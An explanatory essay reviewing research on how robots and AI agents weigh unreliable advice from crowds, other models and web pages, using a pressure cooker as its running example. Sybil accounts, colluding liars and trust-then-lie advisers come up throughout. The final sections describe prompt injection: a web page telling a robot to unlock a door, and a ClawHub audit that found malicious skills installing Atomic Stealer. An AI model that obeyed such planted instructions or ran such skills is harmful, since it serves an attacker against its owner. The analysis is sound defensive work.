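Suppose the robot is practising on a cold, empty pressure cooker whose lid turns either left or right. The adviser with a reliability of 0.75 says "left", and two with a reliability of 0.6 say "right". If "left" is correct, the first adviser is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12. If "right" is correct, the probability of these answers is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Assuming that the advisers are independent and that both directions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives "left" a probability of 0.12/0.21,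 or 57%. The robot therefore follows the advice to turn the lid left 57% of the time and decides for itself the other 43%.

If the two advisers who said "right" are one person with two accounts, their answers should count once. The comparison is then 0.75 × 0.4 against 0.25 × 0.6, and the probability that "left" is correct rises to 67%.

The second account does more damage when the robot has more options. If the robot has eight possible actions and advisers who are wrong pick among the other seven at random, two independent advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence. The action they recommend has an 80% chance of being right, against 15% for the first adviser's. But if both accounts belong to one person, the first adviser's action is the better choice, at 56% against 28%.

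These figures use the formula from a later version of CLUE, summarised in Love, Ajoodha and Rosman's poster *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*. The formula printed in the first paper doesn't divide an adviser's chance of error among the wrong options. With eight options and a lone adviser whose reliability is 0.75, it would give the adviser's suggestion a probability of 30%, although according to the same paper the robot should follow that adviser 75% of the time. With two options, the formulas are identical.

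CLUE can also learn from advisers who are usually wrong. If there are two options and someone with a reliability of 0.1 says "left", that is good evidence for "right". The method of Hosseini and colleagues also reverses the answers of distrusted advisers, and the trust it assigns to someone who answers at random tends towards zero. A consistent liar is much less useful when there are eight options, because each lie rules out only one of them.

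### Good, bad and mixed panels

Love and colleagues compared CLUE with an unassisted agent and with one that always followed advice and chose at random when advisers disagreed. They ran each agent for 80,000 rounds in 100 randomly generated environments, each with 1,024 possible situations and eight actions.

When a single adviser was always right, the obedient agent learned fastest. CLUE learned more slowly because it had to build up trust, but still faster than the unassisted agent. When a single adviser was always wrong, the obedient agent did extremely badly and never found the best policy, while CLUE did almost exactly as well as the unassisted agent.

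The third panel had seven advisers with reliabilities from 0 to 1, so that on average half their advice was right. The obedient agent's performance fell between its results with the good and the bad adviser. CLUE learned even faster than it had from one perfect adviser, since it could use the good advisers' agreement and had more advice to learn from. It also ranked all seven correctly:

| True reliability | CLUE's final estimate |
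|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 25% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 46.7% |
| 75% | 64.5% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 82.0% |

The estimates lean towards the middle, probably because CLUE rates advisers by comparing their advice with its own knowledge, which is poor at first. An adviser who is right while the robot is still wrong gets a low rating, and the first version of CLUE gives that rating as much weight as any later one. The later version gives recent ratings more weight. It also uses advice only when the robot is exploring, so that the robot can eventually do better than its advisers.

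This caution would matter if a robot had to be 99% sure before opening the lid of a hot pot. If it rated perfect advisers at only 82%, it would need four of them to agree independently.

No panel contained several bad advisers working together. In principle, CLUE should handle the liar who controls three accounts out of five. Suppose the robot has learned that those accounts are right 10% of the time and the two honest advisers 70%. If the liar's three accounts then voted "yes" and the honest advisers voted "no", the robot would be more than 99.9% sure that the answer was "no". But it would have to see enough results to learn this before the liar switched to new accounts.

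The results would carry over to a physical robot only if the same situations recurred often, the robot could see the outcomes, and its mistakes did little harm. In the simulations, each situation came up about 78 times on average. A robot that encounters a pressure cooker for the first time has to judge its advisers by their records in other situations. CLUE allows this because it treats each adviser as equally reliable in every situation. Love and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often false, since nurses and orderlies, for example, know different things.

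### Why one score is not enough

Suppose an adviser has answered 90 questions about saucepans correctly and ten about electric pressure cookers wrongly, having learned on a stovetop pressure cooker. A robot that keeps a single record for the adviser would estimate their reliability at 91/102, or 89%, whereas separate records would give 99% for saucepans and 8% for electric pressure cookers. The single score hardly affects how the robot treats advice about saucepans, but it makes the robot trust the adviser about electric pressure cookers, which can burn somebody.

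Separate records take longer to fill. After one wrong answer about electric cookers, the estimate for that subject has fallen only from 50% to 33%. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for other signs of bad advice. Their method, LUNAA, calculates trust for each combination of a situation and a suggested action, using three indicators between 0 and 1:

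- **Consistency** measures how often the person has given the same advice in this situation, over the last ten times at most. The score is 1 if the advice never changes and 0 if the person chose this action half the time or less.
- **Retrospective optimality** compares the best total reward the robot has ever earned after this advice with the best totals for other advice.
- **Behavioural cues** are signs that the person is unsure, such as a slow answer or a changing facial expression.

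The robot sets its trust in an adviser to the lowest of three scores, one of which is consistency. An adviser who suggests the same box nine times out of ten has a consistency of 0.8. If the other two scores are 0.75 and 0.3, trust is 0.3, and the robot rejects the advice at least 70% of the time. The robot also becomes more confident in its own policy as it practises, so it eventually rejects most advice, even from a good adviser.

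Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid fire. The simulated adviser was right everywhere except on one square. When the wrong advice on that square kept changing, LUNAA with only the first two indicators learned faster than an agent without advice. It also beat a method that gradually relied more on its own policy regardless of the situation.

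Even with those two indicators, LUNAA learned more slowly than an agent without advice when the adviser gave the same wrong advice every time. Such advice is perfectly consistent, and an agent that follows it may take a long time to discover that something else works better. Adding a simulated sign of uncertainty, which was wrong only 5% of the time, made LUNAA learn faster than all the alternatives. But when half the wrong advice looked confident, LUNAA again did worse than an agent without advice.

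### When people were wrong about the boxes

The researchers also ran three experiments in which 28 people advised a physical robot through a tablet. Sixteen of them had encountered a robot at most once before. The robot had to sort objects by weight, which it could feel but the participants couldn't.

In the first two experiments, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, which encouraged people to sort by colour. As intended, participants were wrong more often about which box to use than about when to approach or grasp an object. A robot should trust such an adviser about the procedure, but much less about which box to use.

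Scherf and colleagues used the recorded advice for the first eight rounds of training, then continued training without it. With consistency and retrospective optimality, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the method that ignored differences between situations, and it also did better than learning without advice. The real advice therefore had the kind of pattern that LUNAA is designed to find, though the researchers had set up the task to produce that pattern.

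Their third experiment tested whether people hesitate when they are unsure. Participants now knew that weight mattered, and they could see what the objects contained, such as feathers, stones or screws. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. Facial movements were less useful, because the scores didn't clearly separate confident from uncertain advice. The researchers also had to exclude seven participants with beards because the software read their faces poorly.

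Response times reveal doubt, but not necessarily error. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on whether the sorting had worked. They chose boxes slightly faster (median 1.60 seconds) than they gave advice about the procedure (median 1.81 seconds). They were often wrong but had no reason to doubt themselves. People who recommend cold water for an electric cooker would probably answer just as quickly.

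A robot that asks strangers online would have even more trouble interpreting response times, because a slow answer may come from someone who stopped to read the manual and a quick one from a spammer. The robot also can't see the face of someone who replies on a forum.

### Correcting feedback instead of advice

Scherf and colleagues adapted retrospective optimality from REPaIR, a method for judging evaluative feedback. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz chose feedback over advice because feedback arrives after the robot has acted. The robot can compare a rating of "good" or "bad" with the reward before learning from the rating, but it would follow wrong advice the first time it received any.

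REPaIR records the best total reward that followed each action in each situation, and scales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The robot's trust in feedback that calls an action "good" is the scaled total for that action in that situation, and its trust in "bad" is 1 minus that number. The robot keeps feedback it trusts highly, reverses feedback it trusts very little, and discards the rest.

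Suppose the best totals range from −20 to 100 and the robot once earned 88 after moving its gripper left. The scaled reward is 108/120, or 0.9. In one of the paper's simulations, the robot kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.85 and reversed it at 0.05 or below. It would keep "good" for this move but discard "bad", which has a trust of 0.1. It would reverse "bad" only if the move had once led to a total of at least 94.

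Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulation where a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They added REPaIR to three existing learning methods, each of which needs a setting for how much to trust feedback, and varied the share of situations in which the feedback was correct. When it was correct in 40% of situations, two methods did better with REPaIR than with any of the ten trust settings tested without it, and the third did better than with eight of them. When all the feedback was correct, REPaIR did worse than five of the ten settings for one method and six for another, because a robot can take full advantage of correct feedback when it trusts that feedback fully.

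With REPaIR, a robot needed correct feedback in at least 60% of situations (80% for one of the methods) to learn significantly better than a robot that received no feedback. If most of the feedback is likely to be wrong, the robot may gain nothing by collecting it.

The researchers also used REPaIR on a physical arm that was learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a vision system, not a human adviser, and the system could not detect the cup at all in a quarter of the arm's positions. The learning method had a higher average score with REPaIR than without it, but the difference was not significant with five runs of each version (p = 0.44).

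REPaIR and LUNAA can overrate advice when an action's result depends partly on chance, because they record the best result instead of the average. Suppose a robot can't see a pressure cooker's pressure indicator pin, and a stranger tells it to open the pot immediately. If the pot happens to have cooled the first time, the advice gets a high score for retrospective optimality, and a burn the next time does not lower the recorded best.

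### One lie after a good record

In the first version of CLUE, an adviser who has made 98 suggestions, all of them good, has an estimated reliability of 99%. If the next suggestion is a lie about a hot pot, the robot will probably follow it, and the estimate will fall only to 98%. In the later version, if the latest result has a weight of 10%, the estimate falls from 99% to 89%. This limits the damage from a second lie, but the robot will probably still follow the first.

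In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated an agent that allowed for changes in its adviser's quality. The agent chased a target around a grid and received suggestions about where to move. It assigned a probability to each of several levels of adviser quality, from random to nearly perfect, and kept updating these probabilities. When the adviser became worse, an agent that assumed a 5% chance of a change at every step soon recovered, while one that assumed advisers never change took longer.

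This flexibility hurt performance in another test, where the agents could choose when to ask and the adviser always answered at random. The agent that assumed the adviser would not change soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per chase. The flexible agent kept allowing for the possibility that the adviser had improved, so it averaged 5.75 requests and did worse. Both did worse than an agent with no adviser.

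A robot that allows for advisers changing also has to limit how much it trusts one with a good record. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that an adviser has turned into a liar since the last answer, it can never be more than 95% sure of that adviser's next answer. A robot that needs to be 99% sure before it opens a hot pot would then never do so on one person's word, however good that person's record. Asmar and Kochenderfer did not test this, and the worst adviser in their model answers at random instead of lying.

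Love and colleagues warn that a malicious adviser could answer honestly when little is at stake and lie when the stakes are high. It would help if the robot kept a separate record of each adviser's answers to dangerous questions, so that 98 good answers about folding towels would not lead it to trust the adviser about hot pots. A malicious adviser would then have to answer dangerous questions honestly before being trusted on them, which takes longer and helps the robot in the meantime, but a patient one could still build up that trust and then lie.

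### A newcomer with no record

With a uniform prior, a new adviser starts with an estimated accuracy of 50%. If the robot has two options, the newcomer's answer carries no weight, because it is as likely to be wrong as right. With eight options, 50% is generous, since a random guess would be right only one time in eight. Under the formula given later, three new accounts that agree on one of the eight actions would make the robot 98% sure of it, so a Sybil attacker could determine the robot's choice without building up any record.

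The robot can avoid this by starting each newcomer's reliability at one in eight, as if the adviser had already given one right answer and seven wrong ones. The three accounts would then have no effect. But an honest newcomer would need 20 right answers in a row to reach a reliability of 75%, compared with two under the uniform prior, and many people who answer one question on a forum will never answer 20.

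Starting with complete trust is worse. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) warns that a learner that assumes an expert's choices are optimal can fail badly if the expert is imperfect or hostile. In CLUE's formula, if two advisers rated 100% reliable disagree about which way the lid turns, both directions get a probability of zero and the robot can't calculate an answer.

### When the robot never sees the outcome

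A robot might ask whether leftover soup is still safe and serve it on a stranger's advice. If somebody falls ill at work the next day, the robot may never find out. It could then record the meal as a success and rate the stranger as more reliable.

CLUE can also go wrong when the robot has no results. Love and colleagues call a suggestion correct if no other action has a higher expected reward. If the robot has never seen a reward in a situation, its estimates for all the actions are zero, so this definition, read literally, counts every suggestion as correct. A robot should therefore not update an adviser's record until it has evidence about the result.

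Cautious advice is especially hard to check. If the robot follows advice to leave the pot shut for another ten minutes, it doesn't learn whether the pressure had already gone. An adviser who always says "wait" could have no recorded mistakes without knowing anything about pressure cookers.

REPaIR doesn't solve the problem, because it needs a correct reward to compare with the feedback. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't recover from a bad reward signal without another source of information. LUNAA could still use consistency and response times, but neither would expose someone who is confidently wrong. The robot could go back to rating advisers by how well they agree with each other, but that method is weak when advisers collude. It could also rate them on similar questions whose outcomes it does see, though a liar who can recognize those questions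 will answer them honestly.

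## Deciding whether to consult at all

Even if a robot ranks its advisers correctly, the ranking doesn't show whether the best adviser's judgement is better than the robot's own. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) tested a way to find this out, using language models rather than robots and human crowds. One model answered test questions either alone or after reading six other models' answers.

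### Comparing advice with the model's own answer

For each question, BaRe-Mem works as follows:

1. The six advisers answer, and the model also answers on its own.
2. The software estimates the probability that each of the seven answers is right. It considers how well that source has done on similar questions, and also the content of the answer.
3. From these estimates, the model works out whether it is more likely to be right with advice or without.
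4. If it consults, it reads all six answers but gives less attention to those with low estimates.
5. The software checks the answers against known correct ones and updates the estimates.

Questions count as similar if the model's network represents them similarly, so one adviser can have a high estimate for arithmetic and a low one for programming. As in CLUE, every estimate starts at 50%.

Attention sets how strongly each word of the input influences a language model's output. If the best adviser's estimate is 0.8 and another's is 0.4, BaRe-Mem can halve the weight on the second adviser's words. Because the weights are only relative, the best adviser keeps its full weight even if it is nearly always wrong, so the model also needs step 3.

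There, the model predicts how accurate it would be if it consulted:

accuracy with advice = T × r + (1 − T) × (k − d)

T is the trust in the best adviser, meaning the highest of the six estimates. The model's accuracy alone is k, its accuracy with trustworthy advice is r, and d is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. BaRe-Mem estimates T and k afresh for each question and learns r and d from earlier ones. The model should consult if the result is at least k, which happens when

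T ≥ d / (r + d − k)

This threshold applies when bad advice does harm (d is above zero) and good advice helps (r is above k). If bad advice does harm and even good advice would make the model less accurate, the robot should never consult. If good advice helps and bad advice does no harm, the robot should always consult.

Suppose r is 0.85 and d is 0.20. A model that is right 66% of the time without advice should consult when the best adviser's trust score is at least 0.20/0.39, or 0.51. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. Consulting an adviser with a score of 0.6 would raise the first model's accuracy from 66% to 69% but lower the second's from 80% to 75%.

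The first model gains from an adviser who is less accurate than it is, because it can read an answer without following it. If a robot copied its best adviser, it would be right whenever the adviser was right (r = 1) and wrong whenever the adviser was wrong (d = k). The threshold would then equal k, so copying would help only if the adviser was at least as accurate as the robot.

Only the highest estimate counts towards T, so an attacker can't raise T by opening many accounts with poor records, but can raise it with a single account that has a good record.

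### When more of the advice is wrong

Feng and colleagues tested BaRe-Mem on 17,403 harder questions about everyday physics, general knowledge, science, reasoning and language. They replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent, relevant but wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba.

| Share of misleading answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
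|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Majority vote of the advisers | 64.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Reading unweighted advice | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Always consulting, with weights | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| How often BaRe-Mem consulted | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

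Majority voting did worse than Qwen3-14B alone even before anyone tampered with the answers, probably because most of the advisers were weaker than that model. Giving the model its own vote barely helped. When all the advice was misleading, it raised accuracy from 1.2% to 2.8%. Letting the model read the advice was much safer than counting votes, but once a quarter of the answers had been replaced, the model did slightly worse than it did alone.

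The two bottom rows of accuracies separate the value of ranking advisers from the value of being able to ignore them all. The option to answer alone added only half a point when the advice was good, but almost 14 points when all the answers were misleading, because the weights could only be used to favor the least bad adviser.

On an easier set of tasks (school mathematics, programming and finding answers in a passage), BaRe-Mem consulted on 87% of questions when none of the answers were misleading and 85% when all of them were. Its accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 74.5%. Even with unweighted advice, the model never scored below the 72.9% it achieved alone. This may be because a model can reject a wrong suggestion by redoing a sum or checking the passage. The accuracy of majority voting, which involves no such check, fell from 64.3% to 9.4%.

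Feng and colleagues tested a simpler attack than a troll might use. The share of misleading answers stayed the same throughout each run, so the attack showed up early in the records. They did not test advisers who answer honestly for a long time and then lie.

The estimates were also too high for bad advisers. When nearly every answer was wrong, the estimated reliability stayed around 20%. Feng and colleagues explain that in a simple case the formula levels off at about 16% for an adviser who is always wrong. By the same arithmetic, it would level off at about 84% for one who is always right. Such estimates can be accurate enough for choosing between advice and no advice, which only requires knowing which is better, but not for deciding whether to open a hot pot.

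### How many checked answers it takes

Feng and colleagues also varied the number of questions whose checked results they added to the records. Checking about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, clearly improved accuracy over checking none. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off well before they had checked every question.

This is encouraging for a robot that rarely learns whether advice was right, but 170 questions provide about 1,200 graded answers, because an answer key grades all seven answers to each question. A robot that acts on one of several different suggestions usually sees only how that one turned out. BaRe-Mem also learns from both the outcome with advice and the outcome without it, and a robot can't see both.

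The robot also cannot safely replace the answer key with its own opinion. In another experiment, a lead model handed parts of a question to other models and, if it rejected the first model's report, tried a second model. When BaRe-Mem chose which models to try, the task completion rate was 11.6 to 14.2 percentage points higher with exact checks than with the lead models' own checks. One lead model did slightly worse when it checked the reports itself than when it accepted the first report every time.

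### Deciding before the answers arrive

BaRe-Mem decides whether to use answers it already has. A robot that consults crowd workers will have paid and waited for those answers by then, so it also has to decide whether to ask at all.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide when to call for help, using 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels. A person could help by marking a point on the map for the robot to go to. During the same training, the network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in. These predictions resemble BaRe-Mem's k and its accuracy with advice, except that the robot has to predict the value of help before it knows what the helper will suggest.

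The researchers then put the policy on a physical Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and had 20 people supervise it outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking pictures of objects the robot had found. In one session the robot never called for help, in another it called whenever it stopped or made no progress for about ten seconds, and in the third it used the learned policy.

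With the learned policy, the robot called an average of 10.7 times per session and explored 678 square metres. Under the fixed rule, it called 17.0 times and explored 596 square metres. When it never called, it explored 569. About 63% of its calls under the learned policy led to help that worked, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. People reported the lowest workload with the learned policy, although they did not trust the robot significantly more.

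The robot asked for help most often when it expected to make little progress alone, especially if it also expected help to work. In simulation, a simpler version asked whenever its predicted progress alone was low enough and its predicted success with help was high enough. The learned policy explored about 6% more than the simpler version, with both simulated novices and simulated experts, perhaps because it also took later consequences into account.

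These helpers were supervisors who watched the robot and wanted it to succeed, so the study can't show whether the policy would cope with strangers who lie. Exploration also suits BaRe-Mem because the robot can tell from its own map within seconds whether help worked, and a bad suggestion usually just wastes some time. In simulation, the researchers could replay 40 moments with and without help, and they found 7.7 square metres more progress with help. They couldn't make that comparison for a physical task such as opening a pressure cooker, because it can't be replayed.

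If a robot learns about advisers only by asking them, it may never find out that they are good. Asmar and Kochenderfer gave a simulated rover a choice of rocks to sample and deducted as many points for a suggestion as for a sensor reading. An agent that was unsure of the adviser's quality never asked, even when the adviser was nearly perfect. An agent that assumed good advice from the start asked 2.65 times per trip and earned 11.8 points, compared with 10.2 for an agent without advice. When the adviser answered at random, the agent that assumed good advice earned only 3.2. BaRe-Mem can discover good advisers without relying on them first, because it grades their answers even when it doesn't use them. A robot could also test its advisers by occasionally asking about things it already knows.

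### Misjudging its own competence

Both BaRe-Mem and the policy on the Spot depend on the robot accurately predicting how well it would do alone, and its predictions are likely to be least accurate in novel situations. BaRe-Mem partly allows for this by moving its estimate towards 50% when a question is unlike earlier ones, but a question that only looks familiar is more dangerous because it would not trigger this adjustment.

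Suppose a robot treats the pressure cooker as another saucepan and estimates its own accuracy at 0.80, when it is really 0.30. With r at 0.85 and d at 0.20, it would consult only advisers with a trust of at least 0.80, although 0.27 would be enough. It would ignore an adviser with a trust of 0.60, who could have raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.55.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found that software agents are poor at recognising when they need help. The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks, then gave them unfamiliar ones and the option of handing control to a capable simulated expert they had never practised with. They compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments, five of which involved a robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned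 in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several.

Many of the methods relied on how confident the agent was in its next action. To see what was possible, Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with full access to the expert and the unfamiliar tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when given information about the surroundings than when given only the agent's internal signals, which suggests that an agent trained only to do a task doesn't learn much about when it will fail.

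Practice with an adviser seems to help a robot learn when to ask. Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* describes a simulated agent that looked for objects in homes and could ask for directions a limited number of times. During training, a program with access to the whole map taught it when to ask. In unfamiliar homes, it did about 38% better than an agent that asked at random. But the adviser's directions were always right, so the agent only had to learn to recognize when it was lost.

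Whether a robot should ask for help also depends on what it is uncertain about. There are many ways to pick up a cup, so a robot can be unsure which to use and still not need help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) tested a physical robot that asked a person to take over only when none of the movements it could produce would do the task. When the robot had to pick up and place a cup, its human intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a method that asked whenever several versions of the policy disagreed about how to move, and 0.10 when a person watched and decided when to step in.

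### Finding out that it was wrong

A robot that overestimates its abilities can correct the estimate only if it discovers its mistakes, preferably before they hurt anyone. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) had language models control a robot arm in a text simulation. The arm always ended up a fixed distance from where the model sent it. Their method, InfoSeeker, prompted the model to make test movements before it planned the task. With one language model, InfoSeeker reached the target in 80% of trials, compared with at most 6% for four other planning methods. With another, it reached the target in 22%, compared with at most 12% for the others, so telling a model to test its assumptions doesn't guarantee that it will draw the right conclusion.

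A kitchen robot could safely test its grip on a cold, empty pressure cooker, or watch the pin drop as a hot one cools. But if it wrongly believes that a cooker has lost its pressure, opening the lid to check could do harm it can't undo. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, while the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't.

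Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that when some mistakes are irreparable, any learning method in general either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to be learned in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm, an agent can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor.

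The basic idea in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is that the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor in all others. It learns only from what the mentor tells it, so it never has to see the results of its actions. That would suit a robot that can't safely experiment, but the aim is only to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, so a robot with a badly informed mentor could meet that aim and still cause a catastrophe.

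## Advice from web pages and shared skill libraries

If nobody answers a robot's question, the robot can look for published advice. A how-to page is free and available at once, but its writer never saw the kitchen the robot is working in and won't answer follow-up questions. A skill library supplies programs for the robot to run instead of text to read.

### Turning a how-to page into a plan

In *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (2010), Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz presented what they believed was the first system to turn complex web instructions into robot plans. The system used pages only from wikiHow and eHow, to avoid processing fiction as instructions. At the time, wikiHow had about 45,000 sets of instructions and eHow had more than 250,000.

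It handles a sentence such as "Place the cup on the table" as follows:

1. A parser works out the grammar. "Place" is the action, "the cup" is the object, and "on the table" is where the cup should end up.
2. The system looks up what each word can mean. A cup can be a drinking mug or a unit of volume.
3. It chooses the most likely combination of meanings.
4. It writes the result as a goal in the robot's planning language, in this case a cup at a location on a table.
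5. When the plan runs, the robot looks for a real object that fits the description and uses a stored routine for grasping cups.

For step 3, the system relies on prepositions, because "take from" and "take to" usually mean different actions. It picks the object meaning O and action meaning A that maximise

P(O, A | p) = P(O | A) × P(A | p)

where p stands for the prepositions in the sentence. Suppose that, in the training examples, "take" with "to" means putting something somewhere 90% of the time, and that a "cup" in such a sentence is a mug 95% of the time. The system then reads "Take the cup to the table" as moving a mug, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 86%.

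Some of its other rules are cruder. One always matches "it" to the last object mentioned, so after "Lift the lid from the pot and rinse it", the robot would rinse the pot. Another treats "you should" as a plain command, because the planning language can't express the difference.

The table shows the share of instructions that the system converted correctly.

| Instructions | Automatic parsing | Parsing corrected by hand |
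|---|---|---|
| 88 used in training | 65% | 80% |
| 64 new ones | 48% | 56% |

The abstract gives the success rate as "up to 80%", which is the best of these four figures. For the training instructions, the researchers had also added 72 missing links between the system's dictionary and its catalogue of concepts. The 48% figure applies to a robot that finds a page by itself. At that rate, if errors were independent, the robot would convert every step of a five-step page correctly only 2.5% of the time. Some pages were much easier to convert than others. Apparently with hand-corrected parsing, the system converted every instruction for setting a table but only a third of those for boiling an egg. The egg figure rose to 57% after the researchers added a few missing concepts, including "saucepan".

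"Correctly" here means that the plan kept all the relevant information in the sentence. Tenorth and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was good. They also did not run the plans, because too many details were missing and the robot's manipulation skills were too limited.

### What the writer leaves out

People who write how-to pages expect readers to have common sense. One instruction for setting a table gives the cup's position only as "in front of the chair". A person knows this means on the table, not on the floor, but the robot had to infer it from records of where it had previously put tableware. Quantities were harder because the researchers had no good way to infer which items to multiply by the number of guests. Each guest needs a plate, for example, but all of them share one soup tureen.

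The system could detect some of the gaps. Its definition of putting something somewhere required an object and a destination, so it could detect when the page gave no destination. A missing step is harder to detect. A page about pressure cookers might go straight from "turn off the heat" to "turn the lid" because the writer thought it too obvious to mention that the pin has to drop first. The plan would still look complete, because neither of the two steps is missing any information. Tenorth and colleagues expected to find flaws of this kind by running the plan in simulation before the robot tried it.

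Nyga and Beetz analysed a large collection of web instructions in *Everything Robots Always Wanted to Know about Housework* and concluded that robots badly need knowledge specific to each action. *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes*, by Beetz, Klank and colleagues at the same laboratory, describes a public experiment in which two robots made pancakes using web instructions. One robot fetched the pancake mix from the refrigerator, and the other cooked and flipped the pancakes. One dish is too little evidence to tell how often a robot would succeed with an arbitrary page.

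### Robots that search while they plan

Large language models now supply much of the common sense that the 2010 system lacked, and some robots can search the web during a task. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a robot asked to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash bins according to local rules. In Google DeepMind's system, a planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 searches for those rules, looks at the objects and decides where each one goes. It then sends instructions one step at a time, in ordinary language, to a second model that moves the arms.

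Looking up local recycling rules is a good use of a web search. The rules differ between towns and change over time, so a robot can't rely on its training for them. The town usually publishes them itself, and putting a can in the wrong bin does little harm.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by DeepMind's robotics team, tested the system on physical two-armed robots in eight long tasks. Three of them needed a web search: sorting trash, packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, and picking out the food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy couldn't eat. The full system often scored near 80% for progress on the eight tasks, while the arm-moving model scored at most 44% without a planner. Planning errors caused failures in 9% of cases with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the planner, and in 25.5% with a general-purpose Gemini model.

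A planning error here is any wrong plan or instruction. This would include plans based on bad web pages as well as the planner's own mistakes, so the figures don't measure how often the robots found bad advice. The scoring also doesn't account for how much harm an error would do. In the allergy task, the robot earned a third of the points for removing the sardines, a third for removing the granola and a third for doing nothing unrelated. A robot that left the granola for someone with a nut allergy could still score 67%.

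The current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out on July 30, 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it too can call Google Search, and that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

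Neither these announcements nor the safety section of the 2025 technical report describes a safeguard specifically for text that the robot finds online. The safety section does describe automated tests in which one model attacks another with malicious instructions or altered images. The general safeguards could also catch some bad advice. For example, if a web page led the robot to lift something too heavy for it, the planner might refuse, as it might if the idea came from anywhere else.

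Google makes developers responsible for the remaining safety measures. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) warns that the model's safeguards do not replace emergency stops, collision avoidance and a thorough risk assessment. The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This prohibition would seem to cover work with a hot pressure cooker.

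### Facts and orders

A robot can use a web page as a source of facts. For example, a robot sorting its owner's rubbish can read on the town's page that aluminium cans are recyclable, and put a can in the recycling. But a page can also contain text that the robot's software obeys as an order. If the same page contained an instruction for robots to unlock the back door, a robot that obeyed it would be doing a task that the page's author had set and its owner had not asked for.

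A language model can mistake an instruction on a retrieved page for its owner's request because it receives both as text. People rarely make this mistake. Someone who reads "Call now!" in an advertisement doesn't think their employer has told them to make a call.

A robot can't separate facts from orders by grammar alone. "Rinse cans before recycling" is a command, but the robot should probably follow it, because rinsing is part of what the owner asked for. A how-to page consists almost entirely of commands, which are what the 2010 system looked for. The robot should let the text help with the goal it already has, but not change that goal. An owner who asks for help with a pressure cooker has, in effect, authorised the robot to consider a page's steps for opening one, but has not authorised the page's author to decide what else the robot does.

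A robot that keeps to its goal can still act on false information. For example, a web page might say that an electric cooker is safe to open as soon as its timer rings. The claim is on topic and contains no order, but a robot that believed it could burn somebody.

### A library where one skill in eight was malicious

Skill libraries make the problem worse, because using a skill means doing what its author wrote. Robotics researchers have wanted such libraries for years. *The RoboEarth language*, by Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, describes RoboEarth as a web community "by robots for robots", where machines would share object models and descriptions of tasks they had learned. The best-documented warning comes from software agents. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is an online marketplace where they can get skills for it written by other people.

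In early February 2026, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 used a fake software requirement to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. According to SC Media, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov found the malicious skills with the help of his own OpenClaw assistant.

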